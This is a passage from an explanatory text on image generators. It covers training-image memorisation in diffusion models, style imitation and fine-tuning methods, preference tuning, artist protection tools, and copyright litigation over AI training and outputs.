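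The researchers also trained 16 small diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million pictures without choosing any targets. They recovered 1,280 different training images, or 2.5 per cent of the collection. Not choosing targets avoids the bias towards duplicates, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 pictures, and models tend to copy more when trained on small collections.

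### Sofas and film frames

Somepalli and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 random captions from a set of 12 million training images. About 170 of the results, or 1.88 per cent, scored above 0.5 for similarity to an image in that set, and the researchers saw significant copying among them. Captions containing the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced a particular sofa about 20 per cent of the time. None of the 9,000 results matched the image its caption came from, so users can get a copy of a picture whose caption they have never read.

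The 1.88 per cent figure could also be too low or too high. The researchers searched less than 0.6 per cent of the training data, so they must have missed some copies. But their prompts were captions taken from the training data, which are more likely than ordinary prompts to contain phrases that trigger a copy.

In January 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen published *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which showed pictures from Midjourney v6 that were nearly identical to shots from well-known films. Mind Matters' *Cyber Plagiarism* (2024) quotes one of Southen's prompts, which named the actor Joaquin Phoenix, the Joker film and its year, and asked for a screenshot. Other prompts named no film, and the single word "screencap" produced what looked like film frames.

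Marcus and Southen also got Midjourney and DALL-E 3 to produce recognisable characters, such as Darth Vader, without naming the characters in their prompts. Many of these images are more like the Obama portrait than the Lotz photograph, because the character is familiar but the picture may be new. The film frames are better evidence of memorisation. Marcus and Southen did not measure distances or count failed attempts, and they call their near-verbatim results existence proofs, which don't show how often copying happens. Film studios have since sued Midjourney.

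### Why some images are copied

Duplicates in the training set are the best-documented cause of copying. OpenAI tested a forerunner of DALL-E 2 on 50,000 training prompts and found a few hundred copies, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. Almost all were simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training set, such as the same clock showing one, two and three o'clock. A picture that occurs 100 times changes the weights about 100 times as often as one that occurs once. The effect depends on how often a picture occurs relative to the others. Somepalli and colleagues point out that repeating every picture 1,000 times should make no difference if the number of training steps stays the same.

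Very specific captions also encourage copying. If only one training picture has a given caption, the ideal denoiser has no other pictures to average, so it returns that picture whatever the noise. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) reports that follow-up work by Somepalli's group found that captions matter about as much as duplicates, and that models without text copied much less often.

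Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, measured the effect of dataset size and training time. They trained the same small network on different numbers of CIFAR-10 pictures and then generated 500 pictures from each version:

| Training pictures | Training steps | Copies among 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 483 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 401 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
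| 1,000 | 300,000 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

They checked for copies of only 2,000 of the training pictures in the largest set. The results roughly match Bonnaire and colleagues' earlier estimate that copying starts after about 300 steps per picture.

Fine-tuning uses a small dataset and risks training for too long. For *GenAI Confessions* (2025), Bohacek and Farid fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 100 of their own street photographs. They then had the model redraw each photograph from its caption, with a setting that controls how far the result may depart from the original. After 100 training steps, raising the setting made the pictures less like the photographs. After 1,000 steps, the pictures stayed close to the photographs at almost any setting, even the one that makes the model ignore the original and use only the caption.

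### How a copy forms

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) proved in *How Diffusion Models Memorize* that, with a memorised prompt, a diffusion model's first estimate of the clean picture can already be the training image instead of the usual blur. Their proof assumes an ideal denoiser that made very small errors on that image during training.

Guidance then exaggerates the image. At the first step, the estimate without the prompt is close to μ, the average of all the training pictures. If x* is the memorised image and w is the strength of guidance, the combined estimate is about

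μ + w · (x* − μ)

Suppose one latent value is 0.1 in the average picture and 0.3 in the memorised image. With w = 5, the combined estimate is 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.1, far beyond the image's value. The program mixes this estimate into the latent for the next step, so that latent carries a strong trace of the image. The network's second run gets no prompt, but it receives the same latent, so its estimate can also move towards the image.

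If both estimates reach 0.3 by the last step, they don't differ, so guidance leaves the value at 0.3. The copy can therefore be accurate even though the early steps overshot. Guidance amplifies a copy that the prompted estimate has already started, which helps explain why delaying or reversing guidance in the early steps can prevent copying.

### Copied layouts and persistent images

Majhi and Bagchi re-examined 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to reproduce. They generated 1,826 pictures from prompts that trigger these images, but only 39 were pixel-level copies, and those came from five images. Most of the copying was of layout. A fixed similarity threshold does not provide an error rate, so they also generated pictures from 300 captions of training images that the model had not memorised. They then tested whether each of the 61 images resembled its generated pictures more than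 the control images resembled theirs. The test confirmed 36 of the 61, and on average no more than 5 per cent of such findings should be false. A version of the test that looked for occasional copies instead of typical similarity confirmed about 46.

Comparing each picture with a single source can miss copying entirely. Stable Diffusion 2 tends to copy templates, which are layouts shared by many training images. A test that compared its pictures with the one training image matched to each caption confirmed no copies, although 1,184 of 1,576 pictures copied some image on the researchers' list. A test for templates flagged 189 of 197 prompts.

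Sharma and Martiniani found such templates without any prompts or training data. They added noise to a picture, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. In one run, the picture settled into a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, then changed to a room with a white couch. The furniture stayed in place while the art on the walls kept changing. A reverse image search traced both rooms to online shops that paste different artworks into the same scene. Somepalli's group had already identified both scenes as among the most heavily copied.

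Memorised images can also survive further training. Majhi and Bagchi's test confirmed 30 of the 61 images in Realistic Vision 5.1, a model that hobbyists made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. Of these, 29 were among the 36 the test had confirmed in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The bias towards training pictures that Kaiser and Kollmann found during generation also appears when a model removes noise from existing pictures. The model does this more accurately for training images than for unseen ones, mainly at intermediate noise levels, and the gap shrinks with more data. The researchers call such differences structural memorisation, which a search for near-copies cannot detect.

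Token models also reproduce training images. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) recovered 698 of them from a model called VAR-d30. The attack gave the model the beginning of a training image to continue, a much stronger hint than a caption, so the number is not comparable with the 109 from Stable Diffusion.

### Preventing copies, and the cost

OpenAI removed near-duplicates before training DALL-E 2, which cut its dataset by almost a quarter. It then repeated its test on 50,000 prompts, compared each result with the whole training set, and found no copies. People slightly preferred the new model's pictures. On CIFAR-10, the same approach only reduced the number of recovered images from 1,280 to 986, perhaps because other causes of copying remain in such a small dataset. Nasr and colleagues expected removing duplicates to work better on web-scale datasets.

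Developers can also reduce copying by varying the captions. In *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026), Chen, Vice and colleagues used software to detect the objects in each training image and added varying phrases about them to its caption, such as "with a dog in the top left", so that the model trained on several descriptions of each image. They report less copying with similar or better image quality, but they tested older models on a small dataset.

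A stricter method, differentially private training, limits each image's effect on the model and adds noise to every weight update. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, training failed every time.

Other methods change how the program generates a picture without changing its weights. Majhi and Bagchi tested several on the 36 images they had confirmed in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test still confirmed 11 after they added random words to the prompts, but none after they adjusted the prompt's embedding to weaken its influence. The program still made occasional copies, though. Before the adjustment, 39 of the 61 images had at least one generated picture above the 0.5 similarity threshold. Afterwards 21 still did, or nine at a stronger setting.

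These methods can make a picture match its prompt less closely. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, found that with the embedding adjustment, a prompt about a performance produced a picture of two people posing together. Their method spreads each region's attention over neighbouring words in the early steps, then increases the weight on the prompt's words. Its pictures matched their prompts slightly better than a rival method's when both were equally similar to the training images. Steering too strongly away from a memorised prompt can also make the picture incoherent, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026).

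### Testing commercial generators

Most of this evidence comes from old open models, because researchers know which images those models trained on. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) found so few verified examples even for Stable Diffusion XL, released in 2023, that the researchers had to create memorisation by fine-tuning the model on 51 images. Chen, Vice and colleagues describe near-exact copies as rare and difficult to get from modern models.

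Outsiders can test whether a commercial generator trained on a particular image if it lets them upload that image. Bohacek and Farid had Midjourney v6 redraw ten famous images that it seemed to have memorised, along with a set of comparison images. The redrawn famous images were closer to their originals than the redrawn comparison images were to theirs. This is weak evidence because the test used only ten famous images. Stable Diffusion 3 also generated the comparison images, so they may differ from real photographs in ways other than whether Midjourney trained on them.

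Searching for unknown copies is harder. Nasr and colleagues relied on new pictures differing from seed to seed, but pictures from some newer generators vary less. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) requested eight pictures from GPT Image 2.5 for each of 300 prompts. The average similarity between pictures from the same prompt was 0.57, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Similar pictures may therefore reflect a lack of variety instead of a memorised image, and nobody outside the company can check which without the training set.

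Failing to find a copy is weak evidence that a model cannot produce one, because companies can block prompts or results without changing the model. Marcus and Southen describe a DALL-E 3 prompt that at first produced the Star Wars robot C-3PO and later returned a refusal. A test of 50,000 prompts, like the one OpenAI ran on DALL-E 2, also cannot rule out very rare copying. OpenAI now reports 4 billion pictures a week, so a rate of one copy per million would mean 4,000 copies a week.

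## How generators learn styles

A generator can imitate an artist's style without copying any of the artist's pictures. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines style as the overall characteristics that people identify with an artist or movement, such as colour, brushstrokes, composition and perspective. A model can learn these characteristics from captions that name the artist, so nobody needs to label them.

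### From a name to a look

Several hundred training captions might contain the name Georges Seurat. The pictures show a circus, a harbour or a riverbank, but most are made of small dots of colour. A denoiser trained on squared error learns to estimate the average of the pictures that fit the caption. Features that vary between pictures cancel out in the average and shared ones remain, so the name becomes linked to the dots.

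If an artist always painted the same thing, a generator learns the subject as part of the style. Somepalli and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate pictures of dogs in the styles of artists it could imitate well. The more alike an artist's paintings were, the more the style tended to fade when the subject was a dog (a correlation of 0.57). The styles of Picasso and Jean Arp, who worked with many subjects, carried over to dogs better than that of Antoine Blanchard, who painted Paris streets.

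When a user adds "in the style of Seurat" to a prompt for a picture of a dog, the name can influence every region of the picture through attention, including the sky. It also affects every denoising step, and can change the palette and large shapes early on and the brushwork near the end. Guidance strengthens the effect.

When a prompt names two artists, the picture may mostly follow the style the model reproduces better. Somepalli and colleagues found that this usually happened, whichever name came first, when they paired artists in prompts for a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. They tested only five artists, but the result resembles the example of the castle that crowded out the coaster.

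### Measuring style

To measure style, software has to ignore what a picture shows. CLIP embeddings are poor at this because they place two photographs of dogs close together whatever their style. Somepalli and colleagues therefore trained a network on 511,921 pictures from LAION, which they labelled with 3,840 artists, media and movements taken from the captions. Training moved the embeddings of pictures that shared a label closer together, and did the same for flipped, rotated and resized copies of the same picture. The researchers did not use blurred or recoloured copies, because these would have taught the network to ignore style.

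The researchers tested the network on about 80,000 paintings by 1,119 artists. For 65 per cent of the test paintings, the closest match was by the same artist, compared with 59 per cent for CLIP and 0.09 per cent for guessing. Many of the errors were understandable, such as confusing Monet with Sisley or Picasso with Braque. In a smaller test, 30 people without art training did worse than most of the software at picking which of four paintings was by the same artist as a given one.

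For each of 96 artists, the researchers then averaged the embeddings of the artist's paintings and compared the average with pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made when prompted with the artist's name. After inspecting the results, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 means it is clearly present. Seurat scored high, while Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name was popular in prompts, scored low, although the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitated him well.

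### How many pictures a model needs

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures a model needs before it starts to imitate an artist or person. Training many models, each with a different number of pictures by one artist, would measure this directly, but they put the cost at about $10 million for a single artist or person with 100,000 pictures. They instead compared different artists within one already trained model.

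They chose 400 classical and 400 modern art styles, from rare to very common. For each one, they found the LAION captions that mentioned the name and used software to discard pictures that did not show the style. They then generated 1,000 pictures per style, using five prompts and 200 seeds for each, and measured their similarity to the training pictures with the network that Somepalli and colleagues had built. Finally, they sorted the styles by number of training pictures and had a program find the point at which similarity jumped. They did the same for faces:

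| Model | Classical art | Modern art | Politicians | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 | 198 | 234 | 364 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 | 241 | 369 | 527 |

An art expert rated pictures in 20 of the styles, and the ratings agreed with the estimated threshold in 95 per cent of cases. But this check relied on only one expert, and the thresholds are averages for a group of artists. The method also assumes that the model learns equally well from every picture. Some apparent exceptions were counting errors. For example, the model could imitate Gustav Adolf Mossa even though his full name matched only 19 pictures. His surname alone matched 15,850.

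Somepalli and colleagues cite a press report that Rutkowski's work was missing from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.1. But Verma and colleagues point out that this model also had a different text encoder, which they suspect is why it needed more pictures to learn a style. A new encoder could weaken the link between an artist's name and style even if the artist's pictures were still in the training set.

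### Adding a style with a few pictures

Even if the training data contains too few of an artist's pictures for a model to learn the style, users can fine-tune an open-weight model to imitate it. Three common fine-tuning methods use the ordinary training loop but differ in which numbers they change.

Textual inversion changes only one embedding. The user supplies three to five pictures and invents a word for their style. The program puts the word into captions such as "a painting in the style of S*" and adjusts the word's embedding until the error falls, while all the model's weights stay fixed. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the embedding is a list of 768 numbers, or about 3 kilobytes. The method finds the input that brings the network's output closest to the pictures, but it cannot teach the network to draw anything new.

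DreamBooth, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, changes the denoiser's weights. They designed it for subjects such as one particular dog, but people also use it for styles. Training on a handful of pictures soon damages the rest of what a model can do, until every painting comes out in the new style. To prevent this, the program first has the original model make ordinary paintings, x′, and then trains on both kinds:

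‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, "a painting in sks style")‖² + λ · ‖ε′ − ε_θ(x′_t, "a painting")‖²

The first term teaches the new style under a rare made-up name. The second keeps the model's output for ordinary prompts as it was, and λ sets this term's weight. But each style needs its own full copy of the model, which takes up gigabytes.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is the table of weights in one layer, the layer uses

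W + s · B · A

where A and B are two thin tables whose product has the same dimensions as W. A layer that turns one list of 2,432 numbers into another has 5.9 million weights. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, they contain only 77,824 numbers between them, or 1.3 per cent as many. The user can share the small file and adjust the strength of the style by changing s. *DiffSim* (2024) describes LoRA as a way to make new pictures consistent with a few style images. Users restored Rutkowski's style to Stable Diffusion in this way after it had faded from the newer version.

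Some commercial systems don't need training for each new style. Krea 2 users supply one or more reference images, set the strength of each and can mix them. Lee and colleagues report that one of the most common failures was leakage, in which the subject of the reference image also appeared in the new picture.

### Why each product has its own look

A generated picture has a style even when the prompt doesn't name one. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (Breunig, 2025) describes a shared "AI look" of shiny surfaces, bright colours, waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. The first GPT Image model also gave its pictures a warm tint.

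Some of this look comes from the choice of training pictures. Developers often discard images that software scores as ugly, and Lee and colleagues argue that this removes pictures with deliberate effects such as motion blur. After the main training, they fine-tuned Krea 2 on a small set of attractive, hand-picked pictures. The next stage used people's choices between pairs of pictures. Many developers use such choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two pictures people will prefer.

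If the reward model gives pictures A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If two pictures score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person will choose the first is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. HPS-v2.1, a widely used example, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on such choices, and its score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the picture and the prompt.

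The developer then trains the generator to raise its average score, often with a penalty for departing from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty and R(x) the score of picture x, the ideal result is a new distribution proportional to

p(x) · exp(R(x) / β)

Small differences in score can therefore have large effects. Suppose the original model is equally likely to make a glossy portrait with a score of 0.36 and a grainy one with a score of 0.33. At β = 0.01, the glossy portrait becomes about 20 times (e³) as likely as the grainy one, which is now rare. Without the penalty, the generator with the highest average score would make no grainy portraits.

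Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect on FLUX.1 dev. Their test has 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, layouts and lighting. They tuned the model with HPS-v2.1 as the reward in several ways, including two existing methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. Higher is better in every column:

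| Version of FLUX.1 dev | Reward score | Coverage of art styles | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.517 |
| Corrected reward | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 |

The two existing methods raised the reward but made the model worse at drawing in the style a user asked for. They also produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) reports the same problem, with similar characters seen from similar viewpoints.

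The reward model caused part of the narrowing, because it scored smooth, glossy pictures higher than people would have. When Chen and colleagues added the word "realistic" to the prompt of such a picture, its score fell. They learned a correction to the prompt's embedding inside the reward model and tuned the generator with the corrected scores. On a test they designed themselves, coverage of art styles rose above its original level. Tuning on preferences commonly narrows a generator's styles, but a developer can avoid much of this.

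Tuning can also go wrong without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the generator to make the preferred picture of each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Lee and colleagues found that their model did this by making both pictures less likely, with the rejected one's likelihood falling faster. The model drifted from what it had learned earlier and its pictures developed fine-grained faults, so the researchers changed the method to limit the drift. In a later stage, they added a reward model that detects extra fingers and malformed limbs, which general reward models often missed.

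### Midjourney's taste and the user's

Midjourney uses its default style as a selling point. In 2023 the company called version 5.1 "more opinionated" than version 5 and easier to use with short prompts, according to Willison's *Midjourney 5.1* (2023). These traits are related because a short prompt leaves most choices to the model's default style.

Users help shape that taste by rating pictures. Midjourney held "rating parties" before it released V8, and in *V8 Alpha* it asked users to mark pictures they liked or disliked. It also said it was still working on the default aesthetics, and suggested the raw setting to people who wanted plainer pictures. *V8 Alpha* does not explain how the ratings change the model.

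Midjourney has also turned on personalisation by default since V7, as it announced in *V7 Alpha*. Users pick the picture they prefer from each pair they are shown, and the system steers later pictures towards their preferences. According to Midjourney, a profile needs 40 ratings to start and is fairly stable by 200. Midjourney's *Personalization* explains that the stylize setting, which runs from 0 to 1,000, controls how strongly the profile applies. Personalisation could make pictures vary more between users but less within each user's own work. Midjourney's announcements include no measurements of either effect.

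### Do the pictures all look the same?

The best-known experiment on sameness in generated images left people out of the process. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture from a prompt and LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe it in at most 50 words. The description became the next prompt. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 starting prompts, chosen to be as different as possible, at seven levels of randomness in the descriptions.

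One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library and ended in a luxurious red room. The 700 runs ended in about 12 groups of similar pictures, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". The count is approximate because separate analyses for each level of randomness gave more groups.

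The experiment is better evidence about the descriptions than about the generator. The researchers also combined four image generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, and the choice of generator for only 0.2 per cent. Limiting descriptions to 50 words also discards most of a picture's detail each time, and the next model has to fill it in with something likely. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* quotes Hintze, who mainly blames the training data, as saying that the common denominator is "what we take pictures of".

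Other loops drifted less. In *Learning How To Ask* (2024), a loop that began with the words "a happy day" changed from a wedding to a walk in a garden, though each picture still fitted the words. Loops that began with a picture stayed close to it, since a picture fixes far more detail than a phrase. The paper gave these as examples and did not count how often loops drifted. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that successive pictures were usually very similar from the second round onwards. This shows that a loop settles quickly, but not that different loops settle on the same motif.

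The wording of the prompt also matters. *Patterns of Creativity* (2024) analysed 15,000 pictures that users had made with Stable Diffusion, and found that more originally worded prompts were associated with more varied pictures. The study did not assign prompts at random, so it cannot prove that the wording caused the variety. But it suggests that generators tend to produce generic images, and that a specific prompt can counter this tendency.

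### The Studio Ghibli trend

OpenAI released GPT Image in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, and within days social media filled with family photographs and news pictures redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Princess Mononoke*. Users did not have to fine-tune the model; they uploaded a photograph and named the studio. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture and said that the company's graphics processors were "melting". OpenAI limited use of the feature and delayed it for free users. More than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week, in all styles.

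The White House joined in with a Ghibli-style picture of a migrant crying as an immigration officer handcuffed her. Alex Hirsch, an American animator, criticised Altman for profiting from the studio's work. Many commentators recalled that Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, had called an AI animation "an insult to life itself" in a 2016 documentary, but that animation showed a crawling figure and was made long before today's generators. GKIDS, the studio's North American distributor, responded indirectly in a press release for a re-release of *Princess Mononoke*, which referred to "a time when technology tries to replicate humanity".

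OpenAI had set its generator to refuse requests for the style of a living artist, but told reporters that it allowed "broader studio styles". Miyazaki was alive and had directed many of the studio's best-known films, so a rule that covered his name but not the studio's did little to prevent the imitation. The trend also drew attention to whether the law protects a style at all.

### Tools that shield artists' work

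Some artists alter their pictures before they publish them. Glaze, which a team at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes to the pixels. People see nearly the same picture, but a generator's image encoder converts it to numbers typical of a different style. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures should learn the wrong style. Nightshade, from the same team, is meant to damage models that train on pictures without permission. It alters a picture of one subject so that a model learns to associate the caption with a different subject. In the team's own tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could make Stable Diffusion XL produce the wrong images for a prompt.

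Independent tests were less encouraging. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind tested Glaze and two similar tools and found that imitators could get round all three with simple existing methods. In 2025, a team that included researchers from Cambridge and Darmstadt reported that its software detected almost every picture treated with Nightshade and could remove much of the protection.

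The tools can still make imitation harder for people who do not bother to remove the protection. But an artist cannot update the protection on a copy that somebody has already downloaded, and that person can wait for a better way to remove it. The tools also do not protect pictures that a model has already trained on.

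## What copyright law says about generated images

Copyright lets the maker of a picture control copies of it, but it doesn't cover a style of drawing. A family portrait doesn't infringe Studio Ghibli's copyright just by imitating its style. The lawsuits over image generators are about four other questions: whether developers may copy pictures to train a model, whether the finished weights are themselves a copy, whether a generated picture infringes somebody's rights, and who, if anyone, owns it. A developer could train a model lawfully and still infringe copyright when the model draws Darth Vader.

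### Style, characters and individual pictures

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Seurat's heirs could have objected to copies of a particular harbour scene, but not to other painters using dots of colour. Copyright in a photograph similarly protects the photographer's choices, such as the angle, lighting and timing.

American courts also protect a character separately from the pictures in which it appears, if it is distinctive and looks much the same each time. A new picture of Darth Vader in a supermarket can therefore infringe copyright even if it resembles no frame of any film. Researchers who look for memorised images would not count that picture as a copy, just as they did not count Stable Diffusion's new portrait of Barack Obama. The Obama portrait would not be a copy under copyright law either, because nobody holds copyright in a face.

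For plain commercial photographs, it is hard to separate copying a look from copying a picture. EVOX Productions has sued over about 104,000 of its car photographs. In October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss its claims, arguing among other things that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). But the look of a catalogue photograph consists largely of its angle, lighting and background, and copyright protects a single photograph because of those same choices.

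### Copying pictures to train a model

A training program has to download a copy of each picture before it can learn from it, so developers rely on exceptions to copyright. In the United States the exception is fair use, and judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They tend to favor a "transformative" use, one that adds a new purpose or character instead of replacing the original.

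In 2003 and 2007, a federal appeals court in California accepted that it was fair use for image search engines to copy photographs and show them as thumbnails, because a thumbnail helps people find a picture and does not replace it. AI developers now cite these rulings. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief against OpenAI that they do not apply to AI training. It also argues that the Supreme Court weakened the older fair use decisions in 2023, when it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation. The foundation had licensed a portrait of Prince, based on a photograph, to a magazine that might have used the photograph instead.

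The comparison with search engines gives both sides an argument. A thumbnail leads to the photographer's page, whereas a generated picture gives the user no reason to go there. But a search engine shows the photograph itself, while a generator normally shows something new. Judges will tend to favour the first point if they care most about the market, and the second if they care most about what the public receives.

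Two California judges split along these lines in June 2025, in cases about language models trained on books. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not proved harm, but he thought that many competing machine-made works could count as harm in a better-argued case. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well.

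Illustrators have a strong interest in Judge Chhabria's view that diluting the market for an artist's work can count against fair use. A client who can get a picture in an artist's style for a few cents may not hire the artist, even though the generator has copied no particular picture. The US Copyright Office accepted this view of dilution in a May 2025 report. It expected some training to be fair use and some not, and was most critical of commercial models trained on pirated material to make competing works. The report does not bind the courts.

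The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the rights holder. On 29 September 2026 it upheld a decision against ROSS Intelligence (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). ROSS had trained a legal research service on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' database. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, puts the number of protected summaries at 2,243 and emphasises that the court focused on the model's purpose, which was to compete with Westlaw. ROSS lost even though its search tool returned judges' opinions and never showed users the copied summaries. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where most of the image cases are, and a general image generator competes less directly with any one photographer than ROSS did with Westlaw.

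The first class action against image-generation companies is one of those California cases. The illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, and later added Runway. Their copyright claims against all four companies are going ahead, along with claims that Midjourney misused artists' names. Judge William Orrick has postponed the hearing on fair use and other issues twice in 2026, most recently to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He has not set a trial date.

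Licensing deals affect the argument because they show that a market exists for courts to protect. OpenAI has licensed pictures from the stock library Shutterstock for training since 2021, which weakens the claim that developers cannot get permission. Developers reply that no licence could cover billions of web pictures by millions of people. In June 2026 Getty Images announced an agreement with OpenAI. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes it as a display agreement, meaning a licence to show existing photographs, as a search engine does. The agreement does not settle whether a developer needs a licence for training, and it has not ended Getty's lawsuit against Stability AI.

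### The European exception for data mining

European Union law has a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. Rights holders can opt out of it unless the mining is for scientific research. The photographer Robert Kneschke tested the exception by suing LAION, the German association whose list of web pictures supplied Stable Diffusion's training data. The published list contains only links and descriptions, but LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website to check that the picture matched its description.

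Hamburg's higher regional court rejected Kneschke's claim on 10 December 2025, according to its press release (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). The agency's website reserved the right to refuse mining, but not in the machine-readable form the law requires. The court also accepted that building the dataset was scientific research, even though companies could use it. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*.

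The ruling applies only to the making of the dataset. A month earlier, a Munich court had ruled in a case about song lyrics that the exception covers this stage but not copies that remain in a model after training.

### Are the weights a copy?

England's High Court decided on 4 November 2025 that the weights of Stable Diffusion are not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in Britain, and its claim about particular generated pictures after Stability AI blocked the prompts that produced them, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

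The remaining claim was about importing the finished model. British law can treat an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. According to the law firm William Fry, Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stores Getty's photographs, only that making the weights in Britain would have been unlawful. On this reading, an article can be an infringing copy without containing any of the copyrighted work.

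Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, as software is, and that training on infringing copies had altered the weights. But she found that the weights had learned patterns and features and never stored the visual information in the photographs, according to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025). She later gave Getty permission to appeal, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software, according to Tobitt's *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (2025). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. A win there would not settle whether training in Britain needs permission, because the High Court never ruled on that question. The judge noted this in her order, according to Mondaq.

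A week after the Getty ruling, a German court reached the opposite conclusion about a language model. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. According to the Munich regional court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), GEMA's lawyers proved their case by asking ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were. ChatGPT gave recognisable versions, in some tests with web search switched off. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data, and the court thought them too long and complex for the match to be chance.

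The court reasoned that European law forbids unauthorised copying "in any form". An MP3 file counts as a copy of a song although it throws away part of the sound. It therefore did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across the model's weights, or that nobody could locate a particular lyric in them. The judges compared this with a type of JPEG file that scatters a picture's information throughout the file. It was enough that the model could produce the lyrics in recognisable form. OpenAI has appealed.

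The same court extended this reasoning to music in July 2026, ruling against the American company Suno and ordering it to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The court treated the memorised songs as copies in the model and also examined Suno's training in the United States under American law. It found that this training was not fair use, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), which adds that Suno bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs.

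The Freelance says the Suno ruling directly contradicts the Getty ruling. The two rulings do describe the technology in conflicting ways, but the courts had different evidence. GEMA showed the model producing its lyrics, while Getty did not claim that the model contained its photographs. The research on memorisation supports part of each ruling. Stable Diffusion's weights are too small to hold most of Getty's photographs in any usable form. But researchers did extract a few training images, and for those it is hard to defend the statement that the weights hold only patterns.

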